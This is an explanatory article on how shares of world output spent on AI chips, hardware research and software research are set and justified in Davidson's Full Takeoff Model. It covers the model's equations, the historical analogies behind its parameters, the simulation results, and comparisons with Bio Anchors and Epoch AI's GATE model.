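# The share of world output invested in AI compute and R&D in takeoff models

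## How spending shares enter the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a computer simulation of AI progress and economic growth. Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy designed it to estimate how suddenly AI might transform the world economy. Its main output is takeoff length, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, as does nearly all office work. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority.

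Davidson released a draft in January 2023 alongside a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published the official summary that June. The research group Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

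The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) builds on Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept that approach and added spending that speeds up once people see what AI is worth, and AI that helps to improve its successors. The FTM represents this spending as shares of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, that go to computer chips, research into better chips and research into better algorithms.

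### The identity behind the model

In the FTM, what AI can do depends on the largest training run, meaning the one that uses the most computation at a given time. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Since algorithms improve, a FLOP in 2025 may achieve as much as ten did in 2020, so Davidson counts effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to those of 2020. Three quantities multiply together to give it:

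Effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The last term breaks down further:

Dollars spent on the run = GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × fraction of world compute used in the run

If the world spent 10% of GWP on compute and one developer used a tenth of that compute for a single run, the run would cost 1% of GWP. These are about the highest values the model allows.

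Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. This is exactly true only for instantaneous growth rates (the g in e^(gt)), so Davidson uses them throughout. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text, gives a simple example in which dollars spent on the run grow at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% and takes about 13 years to rise by six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson's best guess for the "effective FLOP gap", the distance from 20% automation to full automation, is four orders of magnitude. Takeoff length is roughly that distance divided by the speed of crossing it, and much of that speed comes from spending.

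The fraction of world compute used in one training run can matter more over a short period than the spending shares, though it is not itself a share of GWP. In 2022 the largest known run used less than a thousandth of what the world's chips could do in a year. A single buyer could in principle take most of a big chipmaker's output for a year and do a training run a hundred times larger than any before it, with no change in how many chips the world makes. Davidson has the fraction growing about threefold a year once investors take AI seriously, up to a ceiling of about 10%, after which only the other terms can grow.

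### What each kind of spending buys

Davidson makes what the report calls a "bold assumption" that more spending on compute always buys more chips, never the same chips at a higher price. The reasoning is that supply is the real constraint. Nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips in 2022, because the data centre revenue of Nvidia, the dominant supplier, was about $10 billion. The model's compute share therefore measures chip production at steady prices. If actual budgets rise partly because chips become more expensive, comparing them directly with the model's share would overstate the growth in chip production.

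Chips also last for more than a year. The simulation therefore adds each year's purchases to the stock that already exists:

World compute next year = world compute this year + GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × FLOP per dollar

A jump in the share raises the additions at once but the total only gradually. Davidson found that this makes takeoff slightly slower.

Hardware R&D raises FLOP per dollar. In the equation above, a better design improves only chips bought afterwards, so the benefit of hardware R&D is proportional to later spending on compute. Software R&D takes effect faster because developers can immediately run a better algorithm on every existing chip.

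For both kinds of research, Davidson tries to count real inputs, such as workers and equipment, rather than money. If AI researchers' salaries doubled and their number stayed the same, the model's software investment would not increase.

### Returns to research, and why they come late

To turn research spending into progress, Davidson borrows the semi-endogenous growth model from economics. Its core is a single rule: each time cumulative research input doubles, the output doubles r times. Write A for the level of technology and I for the research input per year. The model holds that

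dA/dt = δ × I × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ, which is less than 1, captures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. Solving this makes A proportional to all the input so far, raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). That exponent is r.

Davidson estimates r by dividing the past growth rate of the output by that of cumulative input. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew 28% a year and cumulative semiconductor R&D grew 5.4% a year, which gives an r of 5.2. Other periods give values from 4.3 (2008–2018) to 7.1 (1970–2008). If r is 5.2, doubling cumulative R&D makes chips about 37 times as cost-effective. At 5.4% growth a year, that doubling takes about 13 years.

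The software figure is much less certain. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2020, a growth rate of 52% in efficiency. Research input grew at about 20%, judging by a salary-adjusted count of computer vision authors. These rates give an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson, following Cotra, halves this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get unusually quick feedback on a standard image benchmark and would probably make slower progress on a kind of system that no one has yet built. Because this is a judgement call, the simulations try values from 0.8 to 5. For both hardware and software, r falls towards zero as technology approaches its physical limits.

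The rule uses cumulative R&D spending, so when annual spending starts growing faster, chips improve at not much more than the old pace for the first few years. If annual hardware R&D has grown at 5% for decades, cumulative spending is about 20 times the current annual budget. If annual spending then starts growing at 17%, Davidson's guess for a world racing to build AI, the cumulative total still grows at only 5% at first, because that year's budget is a twentieth of it. Its growth rate reaches nearly 8% after four years and passes 10% after about eight, a figure Davidson also gives. Chips eventually improve at 88% a year (5.2 × 17%). The model also assumes that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which lengthens the delay.

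Davidson worries that this is too slow, because governments and companies might double their research budgets outright rather than only raise the budgets' growth rate. In the example above, an overnight doubling would immediately lift the growth of the cumulative total from 5% to 10%, an increase that would otherwise take eight years of faster budget growth. The model includes no such jump. The counterargument to Davidson's worry is that the field might not have enough skilled people to use that much money well.

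This problem is much smaller for software. In Davidson's model, annual software input already grows at about 20% and later grows at 25%, so the total has little catching up to do. The gain from faster input growth is also smaller, with software eventually improving at around 31% instead of the 25% that 20% growth would have given.

### Wake-up, and what the growth rates apply to

Each of the three kinds of spending grows at one rate until an event that Davidson calls "wake-up", then at a faster rate until it reaches a cap, and after that only as fast as the economy. Growth in hardware R&D spending, for instance, rises from about 4% to 17% at wake-up.

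Wake-up is the point at which investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. In the FTM, it comes when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to workers, so Davidson values automating 1% of tasks at about $500 billion a year. At that rate, 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. The threshold depends on what AI could do rather than what it earns. Davidson expects impressive demonstrations to persuade people well before the revenue arrives.

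Using one switch for the whole world is crude, because investors change their minds at different times, and a chip company may do so years before a finance ministry. Takeoff length is measured from 20% to 100%, so wake-up, which happens at 6%, always comes before the measured period. The slower rates before wake-up affect when takeoff begins and how much room for growth remains by then, but spending during takeoff follows the faster rates or is held at the caps.

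The 22% growth rate for compute after wake-up is growth in dollars spent, not in the share of GWP. GWP grows at about 3% without help from AI, so an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* puts growth in the share spent on compute at about 19%. Over ten years at these rates, spending rises ninefold and its share of output rises 6.7-fold. The R&D figures of 17% and 25% are likewise growth in real inputs, and the same subtraction would put the growth of their shares at about 14% and 22%.

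Three percentage points matter in the FTM because GWP does not keep growing at 3%. They would be negligible in an ordinary economy.

### How automation feeds back into spending

When AI takes over some tasks, people move to the remaining ones and total output rises. The same share of that larger output then buys more chips. More chips allow a larger training run, which leads to more automation, and the cycle repeats. Davidson adds any extra economic growth to the growth of compute spending, so if AI raises GWP growth from 3% to 5%, spending on compute grows at 24% instead of 22%. Once the share reaches its cap, spending still grows with GWP.

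A simplified version of the model shows when this starts to matter. Let f be the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. Then GWP is

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

where K is physical capital, L is human labour and C is the effective compute that runs AI workers. AI's contribution to economic growth is therefore half of f times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100%, AI adds as much to the growth of compute spending as rising human investment does (22%) once it performs about 45% of tasks.

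The crossover comes earlier in research, at about 25% of tasks. AI does research directly, and after wake-up the model assigns research a fast-growing share of the world's compute. The effects of human investment and AI multiply, so if each doubles the input to hardware research, the total is four times as large.

These thresholds are somewhat too low. The full simulation instead uses production functions that Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls CES (constant elasticity of substitution). In Davidson's version, plentiful AI labour can only partly make up for a shortage of people or machines, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. On the other hand, the model assumes that automation helps chip production no more than it helps other industries. Davidson considers this conservative, since if chips were in high demand, more AI workers would presumably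 be assigned to making them.

### Investment by assumption

In the FTM, the user enters the growth rates, the wake-up threshold and the caps that determine investment. The model has no firms that compare the cost of a training run with the profit it might bring, and no lenders who might refuse to pay for it. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations, describing the investment rules as "hacky assumptions". Epoch AI later built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment is a choice.

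The argument for the simpler approach is that supply limits investment. If AI is plainly worth trillions of dollars a year, buyers will take every chip that factories can produce, and the useful question is how fast the factories can expand. A modeller can look for evidence on that without a theory of what investors want. But this argument assumes that AI companies can collect a good part of the value they create. If competition drove their prices down to cost, AI could be worth trillions to its users while its developers struggled to pay for the next training run. Investment might then stall well short of any limit on supply, but in the FTM it would keep growing.

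## Historical evidence behind the chosen values

Davidson argues that investment would grow fast because AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while the market for AI chips was worth perhaps $20 billion around 2022. Once investors noticed this potential, they would want to spend far more. The growth rates after this wake-up are therefore guesses at how fast factories and research fields could absorb the money. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and adds that one significant figure would suit them better than two.

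| | Starting level | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Plausible range after wake-up | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI chips $20 billion (0.02% of GWP); all semiconductors $550 billion (0.65%) | About 20% | 22% | 10–40% | 10% of GWP |
| Hardware R&D | $70–80 billion (0.08–0.09% of GWP) | 4–5% | 17% | 8–35% | 3% of GWP in the full text, 1% in the summary |
| Software R&D | 0.02% of GWP (about $17 billion) | 20% | 25% | 15–40% | None stated |
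| Fraction of world compute in the largest run | About 0.01% | About 55% until 2030, then none | 72–75% or 110% | 55–450% | 10% of world compute |

The percentages of GWP assume an $85 trillion economy, the figure Davidson uses for most of these calculations, though he uses $100 trillion elsewhere. Two of the growth rates before wake-up are inferred from his guesses. Davidson guessed that by 2030 world spending on suitable chips would grow about fivefold and spending on the largest run about 400-fold, which implies annual growth of roughly 20% for compute spending and 55% for the fraction of it that goes to the largest run.

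Davidson "would be surprised" if the true values fell outside the ranges for the three kinds of spending. For the simulations, Epoch AI's public code, the *Full Takeoff Model*, takes an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value for each input from a separate spreadsheet and treats them as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Neither the code's instructions nor Davidson's chapter on investment lists these values, and the chapter also gives no cap for software R&D. We therefore can't assume that the ranges in the table are the percentiles used in the simulations.

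### How fast chip production could grow

The 22% for compute is an estimate of how fast the world could make more chips if it tried about as hard as it could. To make this estimate, Davidson looked for industries that had grown under heavy demand.

The growth of the semiconductor industry as a whole is the least useful evidence, because ordinary demand limited it and demand after wake-up would be much stronger. The industry's revenue grew at 6% from 2012 to 2020 and at 18% over the last two of those years.

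TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, is a better guide because one firm can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals. Its revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Higher prices could explain some of this, but capital spending was growing about 35% a year, which suggests that TSMC was adding capacity. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. TSMC can also recruit engineers from other chip makers, which the world as a whole can't do.

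Munitions production in the Second World War comes closest to the situation in the model, since governments wanted nearly unlimited amounts and the figures measure output. In most of the countries Davidson examined, production grew at 20–45%, and in the United States at up to 80% from a lower base. But much of the increase came from refitting existing factories, and there is no stock of other factories that could be refitted to make cutting-edge chips. The war also lasted only six years, less time than spending would need to reach the model's 10% cap. At Davidson's 22%, with GWP growing at 3%, spending would take about 14 years to reach the cap from the size of the whole semiconductor industry, and about 32 years from the size of the AI chip market alone.

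The last analogy is the time it takes to build a fab (a chip factory), which is two to five years. If the number of fabs doubled in that time, production would grow at 14–35% a year. Davidson imagines the staff of each existing fab helping to build one more while training new people, and admits that this feels aggressive. The inference is also shaky because construction time determines how long new capacity takes to arrive, not how many fabs the industry can start at once. The growth rate depends on that number, which depends on equipment, money and skilled people.

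Davidson dropped the industry-wide figure and turned the other three into rough ranges: 15–30% from TSMC, 20–30% from munitions and 10–25% from fabs. Their midpoints average 22%. The munitions and fab ranges are lower than the raw figures because Davidson reduced them for the reasons above. Without any reductions, the average would be 26%. Davidson also considered the AI chip market, which was growing at about 30%, but gave it little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips from existing production lines.

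*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's work, objects that Davidson averaged several lower bounds on the effective FLOP gap as though each were an estimate. Though made about a different part of the report, the objection also applies to the chip analogies, which are bounds of a sort. If chips are harder to scale up than shells, wartime growth is closer to an upper bound than to a central estimate, while peacetime semiconductor growth is closer to a lower bound. Reducing the figures helps, but the size of the reduction rests only on Davidson's intuition.

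That leaves a wide range of 10–40%. Davidson says growth below 10% "just feels very low" for a world doing its best to expand production. Growth above 40% would double production in less than 21 months, which seems too quick for such a complicated process.

### How fast research could grow

Davidson chose the 17% for hardware R&D without a comparable calculation. He looked at several series, noted whether each one supported a higher or lower value, and picked a number.

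After the Second World War, the United States deliberately expanded its research. Federal spending on defence R&D grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, after inflation, and civilian R&D at 17% from 1950 to 1966. Space R&D grew at 36% from 1954 to 1966. Because these expansions lasted more than a decade, they are better evidence of sustained growth than wartime munitions. The space figure is the least comparable, because the space programme began from a small base, whereas semiconductor research already cost $70 billion a year.

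More recently, R&D spending at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, grew at 17% from 2016 to 2021. At Nvidia it grew at 19% over the same period and at 14% from 2005 to 2021. Both firms faced strong demand and could hire from competitors. At TSMC, however, research spending grew at only 4–5% while spending on factories soared, so strong demand for chips doesn't automatically lead to rapid growth in chip research.

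Research fields normally grow more slowly. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates growth rates of 2% to 10% for various fields, with growth in semiconductor research slowing from about 10% to about 4%. Davidson expects hardware research after wake-up to grow at least as fast as the top of that range. For someone about to spend $1 trillion on compute for one training run, it would be worth spending $500 billion on research that doubled the compute each dollar buys. People from physics, finance and materials science could also join the field.

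Davidson leaned towards growth of about 20% a year because of the federal and corporate evidence, while ordinary fields suggest 10% or less, so 17% is a reasonable compromise. The full text gives a doubling time of 3.5 years for this rate, but that would require 20% growth. At 17%, spending doubles in about four years, as the published summary states. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8%, since ordinary fields sometimes reach that, or above 35%, which would double the field in two years.

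For software R&D, the evidence comes from a dissertation in which Tamay Besiroglu counted the people who wrote machine-learning papers and weighted them by the average salary of scientists in their countries. After Davidson's adjustment for inflation, research input from 2012 to 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Davidson suspects all three rates are too high, because authors are not the same as full-time researchers and a national average salary overstates the contribution of newcomers, who are mostly young.

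Davidson chose growth rates of 20% before wake-up and 25% afterwards. The second is higher than the hardware rate because software research started from a smaller base and was already growing faster than 17%. Oddly, though, two of the three subfields were growing faster before any wake-up than the model's central growth rate for the period after it.

The choice is less cautious than it looks, because Davidson had already used the 20% figure to estimate the returns to software research. Using 42% instead would have cut the estimated returns by about half, so faster growth in research would have produced roughly the same progress. The forecast would change substantially if research growth accelerated far beyond its historical rate, whatever that rate was, but the move from 20% to 25% is a small acceleration.

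The starting levels are also rough. Davidson estimates spending on AI software workers at $10–100 billion by multiplying DeepMind's budget of about $1 billion by 10 to 100, but elsewhere puts it at $10–20 billion. The model's starting workforce of 1.6 million people is 0.02% of the world's population, and Davidson concedes that it is ten to a hundred times too large. A footnote on hardware gives 16 million researchers as 0.02% of the world's population, but the correct share is 0.2%.

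### The largest run's fraction of world compute

Davidson could extrapolate growth in the fraction of AI chips devoted to one training run directly from a historical record. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, a growth rate of 210%. Davidson subtracted 30% for cheaper computation and another 30% for higher world spending on chips, leaving 150% for the fraction. At that rate the fraction rises tenfold every 18 months.

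Davidson expected the engineering to get harder, since developers would have to make more and more chips work efficiently on one task, and settled on a tenfold rise every two years, or about 110%. A hundredfold rise in one year seemed conceivable, as did a tenfold rise over four years.

The same chapter, however, uses 75% in its totals, and in the published summary Davidson gives 72%, described as "~3X per year". Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, while 72% is about a doubling. In the summary's example of a short takeoff, a tenfold increase takes three years, which fits the lower figure, so Davidson probably meant 72%. A hundredfold increase in the fraction would take about six years at 72% and four at 110%.

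The room for such an increase is also uncertain. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, spent about ten hours estimating the world's computing capacity for Davidson. The separate graphics processors best suited to AI could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP if they ran non-stop for a year. Including the processors in phones and other devices raises this to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Davidson thinks either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

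Davidson's ceiling of 10% could be reached, for example, by using 30% of the world's compute for four months. In 2022, the ceiling left room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. Davidson expected that room to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030, as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips.

### Where the caps come from

Davidson derives the cap on compute spending from the share of GDP that goes to wages, which is about 60%. If AI came to do the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share on renting the chips that AI runs on. Davidson lowers this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI, and because AI might earn less than people do now if shortages of machines and materials limited what extra thinking could produce. The resulting ceiling for the largest training run is 1% of GWP, compared with 0.25% in Cotra's Bio Anchors.

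The wage argument is a good reason to think that spending could rise far above its 2022 level. It gives much less support to 10% in particular, because it doesn't determine the size of the cut. Davidson had evidently made a smaller cut at some stage, because the text right after the 10% cap reads "Why 30%?", and a later footnote gives the largest run as up to 3% of GWP, a tenth of 30%. At Davidson's growth rates, the share would take about six years to rise from 10% to 30%.

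The 3% cap on hardware R&D is also based on the abandoned 30% figure. Davidson notes that semiconductor revenue was $550 billion and R&D $70 billion, and calls this a ratio of six, though it is nearly eight. If revenue grew to $30 trillion, about 30% of GWP, a ratio of six would put R&D at $5 trillion. Davidson halves that to $2.5 trillion, or about 3% of GWP, because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research.

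If the starting figure is 10% instead, a ratio of six gives a cap of 1.7% of GWP, and the correct ratio gives 1.3%. Halving these caps too would bring them just below 1%, but Davidson would have less reason to do so, since neither exceeds what the world already spends on research. In a footnote to the summary, Davidson puts the model's cap at 1%, which is consistent with the lower compute cap and makes the 3% look like a leftover.

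### How long spending could keep growing

The gap between the two caps matters less than one might expect, because both are far above the starting point. Suppose hardware R&D starts at $70 billion in an $85 trillion economy, which is 0.082% of GWP. Spending grows at 17% and GWP at 3%, so the share grows at 14%:

Years to reach 3% of GWP = ln(3 / 0.082) / (0.17 − 0.03) ≈ 26

By then GWP would be about $184 trillion and hardware R&D about $5.5 trillion. Davidson says the cap allows about 20 years of growth, but his calculation fixes the cap at $2.5 trillion, 3% of initial GWP. A 1% cap would allow about 18 years.

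The definition of hardware R&D makes a bigger difference. Davidson counts all semiconductor research, but notes that progress in chips may also depend on wider R&D in computing and electronics, which totals about $400 billion. Starting from that figure, spending would reach 3% of GWP in about 13 years. Research specifically on AI chips cost only a few billion dollars, and starting from $4 billion, spending would take 46 years to reach 3%. Davidson thinks the narrow definition is more relevant in the short run, when designers can adapt existing technology to AI, and the broad one in the long run, when further progress requires new kinds of computer.

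These calculations, like the model, leave out the one-time jump in research budgets that Davidson worries about. If budgets doubled at wake-up, they would reach either cap about five years sooner. Most of the historical series could not have revealed such a jump, because growth averaged over 5 or 15 years looks the same whether budgets rose steadily or jumped in the first year. The exception is covid-19 research, where the number of published papers rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson took this as evidence that scientists can change fields quickly, but doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as established experts.

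The reviewer's comments do not challenge any of the spending rates or caps, but this is weak reassurance because the reviewer read only the summaries closely and skimmed most of the full text, including the chapter on investment. One general criticism that does apply to these values is that Davidson had not tested the model against the past. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the following ten years. For investment, this would test only the growth rates before wake-up, because the faster rates describe a response to AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and no such AI existed in those years.

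## What simulations show about the effect of investment

Davidson does a simple calculation of how takeoff would go if companies used new AI systems only for demonstrations, which attracted money but did not speed up research or the economy. Takeoff would then depend on human investment alone. After wake-up, the effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Once the run uses 10% of the world's compute, that fraction stops rising and growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year.

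Dividing an instantaneous growth rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, converts it into OOMs a year, so 0.4 OOMs a year is a growth rate of about 92%. Spending on compute accounts for 22 percentage points of this, and better chips and algorithms account for the rest.

The rising fraction covers one of the 4 OOMs in Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap. Spending, chips and algorithms have to cover the other three:

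3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to 8. The fraction rises during the same years, so it adds no time.

If chip production could expand at 44% a year instead of 22%, the pace would rise by about 0.1 OOMs a year and the crossing would take 6 years. Doubling the growth of compute spending therefore shortens takeoff by only a fifth. The table shows the effects of other changes to the same calculation, made one at a time.

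| Assumption | Years to cross a 4-OOM gap |
|---|---|
| Davidson's values | 7.5 |
| Compute spending grows at 44% | 6.0 |
| Compute spending grows at 40%, the top of Davidson's plausible range | 6.3 |
| Compute spending grows at 10%, the bottom of that range | 8.6 |
| Compute spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% | 9.4 |
| The largest run's fraction of world compute can rise 100-fold, not tenfold | 5.6 |
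| The fraction can't rise at all | 10.0 |

Even if the share of gross world product spent on compute never rose, takeoff would last only about two years longer. How much room there is to concentrate existing chips in one training run affects the length of takeoff at least as much.

### What automation adds

With automation left out, the full simulation takes about 12 years in the best-guess scenario. This is longer than the simple calculation suggests because the simulation includes more delays. For example, manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories before they can produce a new chip design.

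Automation then cuts the 12 years to about 5. Spending that grows at 22% a year only triples in five years, which covers about half of one of the four orders of magnitude. Spending grows somewhat faster than that in the simulation, but only because automation enlarges the economy.

Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. A tenth of takeoffs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. These figures exclude runs in which full automation had not arrived by 2100, which were at least a tenth of the total. Excluding them probably makes takeoff look faster, because AI that is harder to develop also tends to have a slower takeoff.

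For most inputs, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Davidson describes the conservative and aggressive values as hard limits, although the public code's instructions mention percentiles. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks comes from a separate distribution, adapted from Bio Anchors.

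Davidson redraws any set of inputs that implies AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff from about 5 years to 4. The remaining year comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than other work.

Davidson assumes a strong correlation among the growth rates drawn for the different kinds of investment, so a run with fast growth in compute spending usually has fast growth in research spending too. He also assumes a medium correlation between low training requirements and fast investment growth, since spending would start from a lower base if AI were easier to build.

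These correlations make very short and very long takeoffs more common. In the simple calculation, varying compute spending alone across its plausible range gives takeoffs of 6.3 to 8.6 years. Varying software research spending across its range at the same time widens this to between 5.4 and 10.2 years. Davidson suspects that the assumed correlations are too strong, in which case the simulations produce too many takeoffs at both extremes.

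### Why investment growth ranks low

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson and Epoch AI varied each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. Davidson ranks these seven as the most important for takeoff length:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much less than double the progress a doubling of research effort brings.
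4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the research tasks that AI can't do hold back the others.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

None of them is a spending share or a growth rate of investment. One reason is that Davidson is far more uncertain about the other inputs than about investment. Closing a gap of 8 OOMs takes eight times as long as closing a gap of 1 OOM at the same speed, whereas raising the growth of compute spending from 10% to 40% only raises the speed from 0.35 to 0.48 OOMs a year. Another reason is that the third and fourth inputs determine how much progress research money buys, and if doubling a research budget brings little extra progress, its growth rate hardly matters.

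The cap on compute spending matters even less. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation typically reaches full automation before the world spends 10% of GWP on compute. Even if spending started at the size of the whole semiconductor industry, it would reach only 1.7% of GWP after five years, so raising the cap to 30% would change nothing in such a run. Spending would have time to reach the cap only if takeoff were slow or began long after wake-up.

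The limit on the largest run's fraction of world compute is much more likely to bind, since Davidson expects training runs to reach it within a few years of wake-up. How quickly the fraction rises matters most when the gap is small. Suppose the fraction has room to grow a hundredfold. At Davidson's 72% growth rate, the simple calculation gives 5.6 years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs and 2.8 years to cross a gap of 2. If a developer made the whole increase in one year, which Davidson finds conceivable, the larger gap would still take 5 years, but the smaller one would take only about 10 months. Davidson finds that takeoffs of under a year come mostly from a small gap combined with plenty of room for the fraction to grow, or from AI that has already automated much of AI research before takeoff begins.

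Davidson points out that enormous early training runs would make a sudden takeoff less likely, because they would leave little room for a jump when AI became really capable. But he adds that they might also impress investors and bring wake-up forward by years, leaving less time to prepare.

The example also shows why varying one input at a time can mislead. A much faster rise in the fraction shortens takeoff by only about half a year when the gap is 4 OOMs, but by 70% when the gap is 2 OOMs. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* makes the same general objection and recommends averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and measuring how closely each input correlates with takeoff length across the Monte Carlo runs. Epoch AI itself calls the importance analysis "superficial". The ranking is good evidence that investment growth matters little near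 Davidson's best guesses, but weaker evidence about the rest of the range.

### Simpler spending rules

Cotra's Bio Anchors uses a simpler rule. Spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows with the economy at 3% a year. Chips and algorithms each improve by about 28% a year. The largest run grows by 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later, so closing a 4-OOM gap would take 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower.

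In the FTM, spending on the largest run grows at nearly 100% after wake-up and then at 22%. Davidson estimates that this faster growth brings full automation about two years closer than in Bio Anchors, and that partial automation brings it about six years closer. These estimates are for the date of full automation, which also depends on progress before takeoff, so they don't measure how much shorter takeoff becomes.

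A hyperbolic growth model gives the share of world output a more direct role. Suppose AI can do its own research, and let x be the resources that go into improving it. If those improvements add to the resources available for the next round, then

dx/dt = c × x^(1 + b)

where c and b are positive constants. Growth keeps accelerating, and x would become infinite after 1 / (c × b × x₀^b) years, where x₀ is the starting level. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but the formula gives a rough idea of how long the acceleration lasts.

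If b is 0.5, starting with ten times the share of GWP makes this period about 3.2 times shorter (the square root of 10). In Davidson's simple calculation, the same tenfold increase would cover one more of the 4 orders of magnitude and cut takeoff from 7.5 years to 5. The hyperbolic model is more sensitive to the starting share because early resources speed up all later growth. It also overstates what a very large share could buy, since suddenly trying to spend half of world output on AI would mostly raise the price of chips and engineers.

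### Investment as a choice

All these models impose an assumed path or level of spending. In Epoch AI's GATE (short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an imaginary social planner decides each year how much of world output people consume and how much goes into ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses whatever maximises the lifetime welfare of a typical household:

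∫ e^(−(ρ − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume sooner, n is population growth, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Investing in AI means consuming less now to be richer later.

The planner also has to pay extra to expand quickly. The FTM assumes steady chip prices, but GATE includes a steep adjustment cost. With the default values in Epoch AI's documentation, the formula multiplies the normal cost of new chips by

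((1 + x)^4 − 1) / (4x)

where x is twice the fraction of the existing stock that the planner adds in a year. Adding a quarter of the stock doubles the cost per chip, and adding as many chips as already exist makes each one ten times as expensive. A given share of GWP therefore buys much less computing power in GATE during a rapid expansion than it would in the FTM.

At default settings, the planner in *GATE* immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, although compute investment starts at about $200 billion. *GATE* also projects that spending on compute alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI released the model in 2025. In the FTM, a fiftyfold rise in that share would take about 21 years after wake-up.

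The planner spends so much because the default settings make the payoff enormous and certain. Every task will eventually be automatable, and the planner knows this from the start. If full automation doubled a $100 trillion economy, having it a year sooner would be worth roughly $100 trillion before discounting, so an extra $20 trillion would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by about ten weeks. The planner therefore invests long before AI produces much of value, without needing a wake-up first.

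Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic and attributes it to simplifications in the model, such as the assumption that AI software can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. It recommends using GATE to study how investment and automation affect each other, not to predict amounts. The numerical solver also becomes unreliable for some combinations of inputs, according to the documentation.

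An optional setting makes investors less certain about how many tasks AI can automate. In Epoch AI's example, they initially assign a 50% probability to a limit of at most half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80% of tasks, and 20% to no limit. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the model splits the first 50% equally between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. The usual rule for updating probabilities would give 60% and 40%. Investment starts lower and responds to evidence, which seems a more natural account of wake-up than the FTM's single switch.

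In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt credits GATE with a better account of how AI earns money that pays for more chip factories, but objects to "fatal" assumptions that amount to ignoring superhuman performance. Greenblatt could not tell how the model handles AI researchers that improve with more training, or AI that helps to build factories faster. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considers most likely.

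GATE has far more investment than the FTM, but some researchers still find its transition too slow. Its large economic gains from automation arrive over roughly a decade, while the FTM's median takeoff is 3 years. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a huge investment share isn't enough for a fast takeoff.

Choosing the best investment is also hard because it requires defining "best". If a company's only goal were to have the strongest possible model at the end of the year, its best plan would be to run only experiments until a certain date and then put all its compute into training, whereas real companies do both at once. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses assumptions about how companies divide their compute among experiments, training and running AI instead of calculating the best split.

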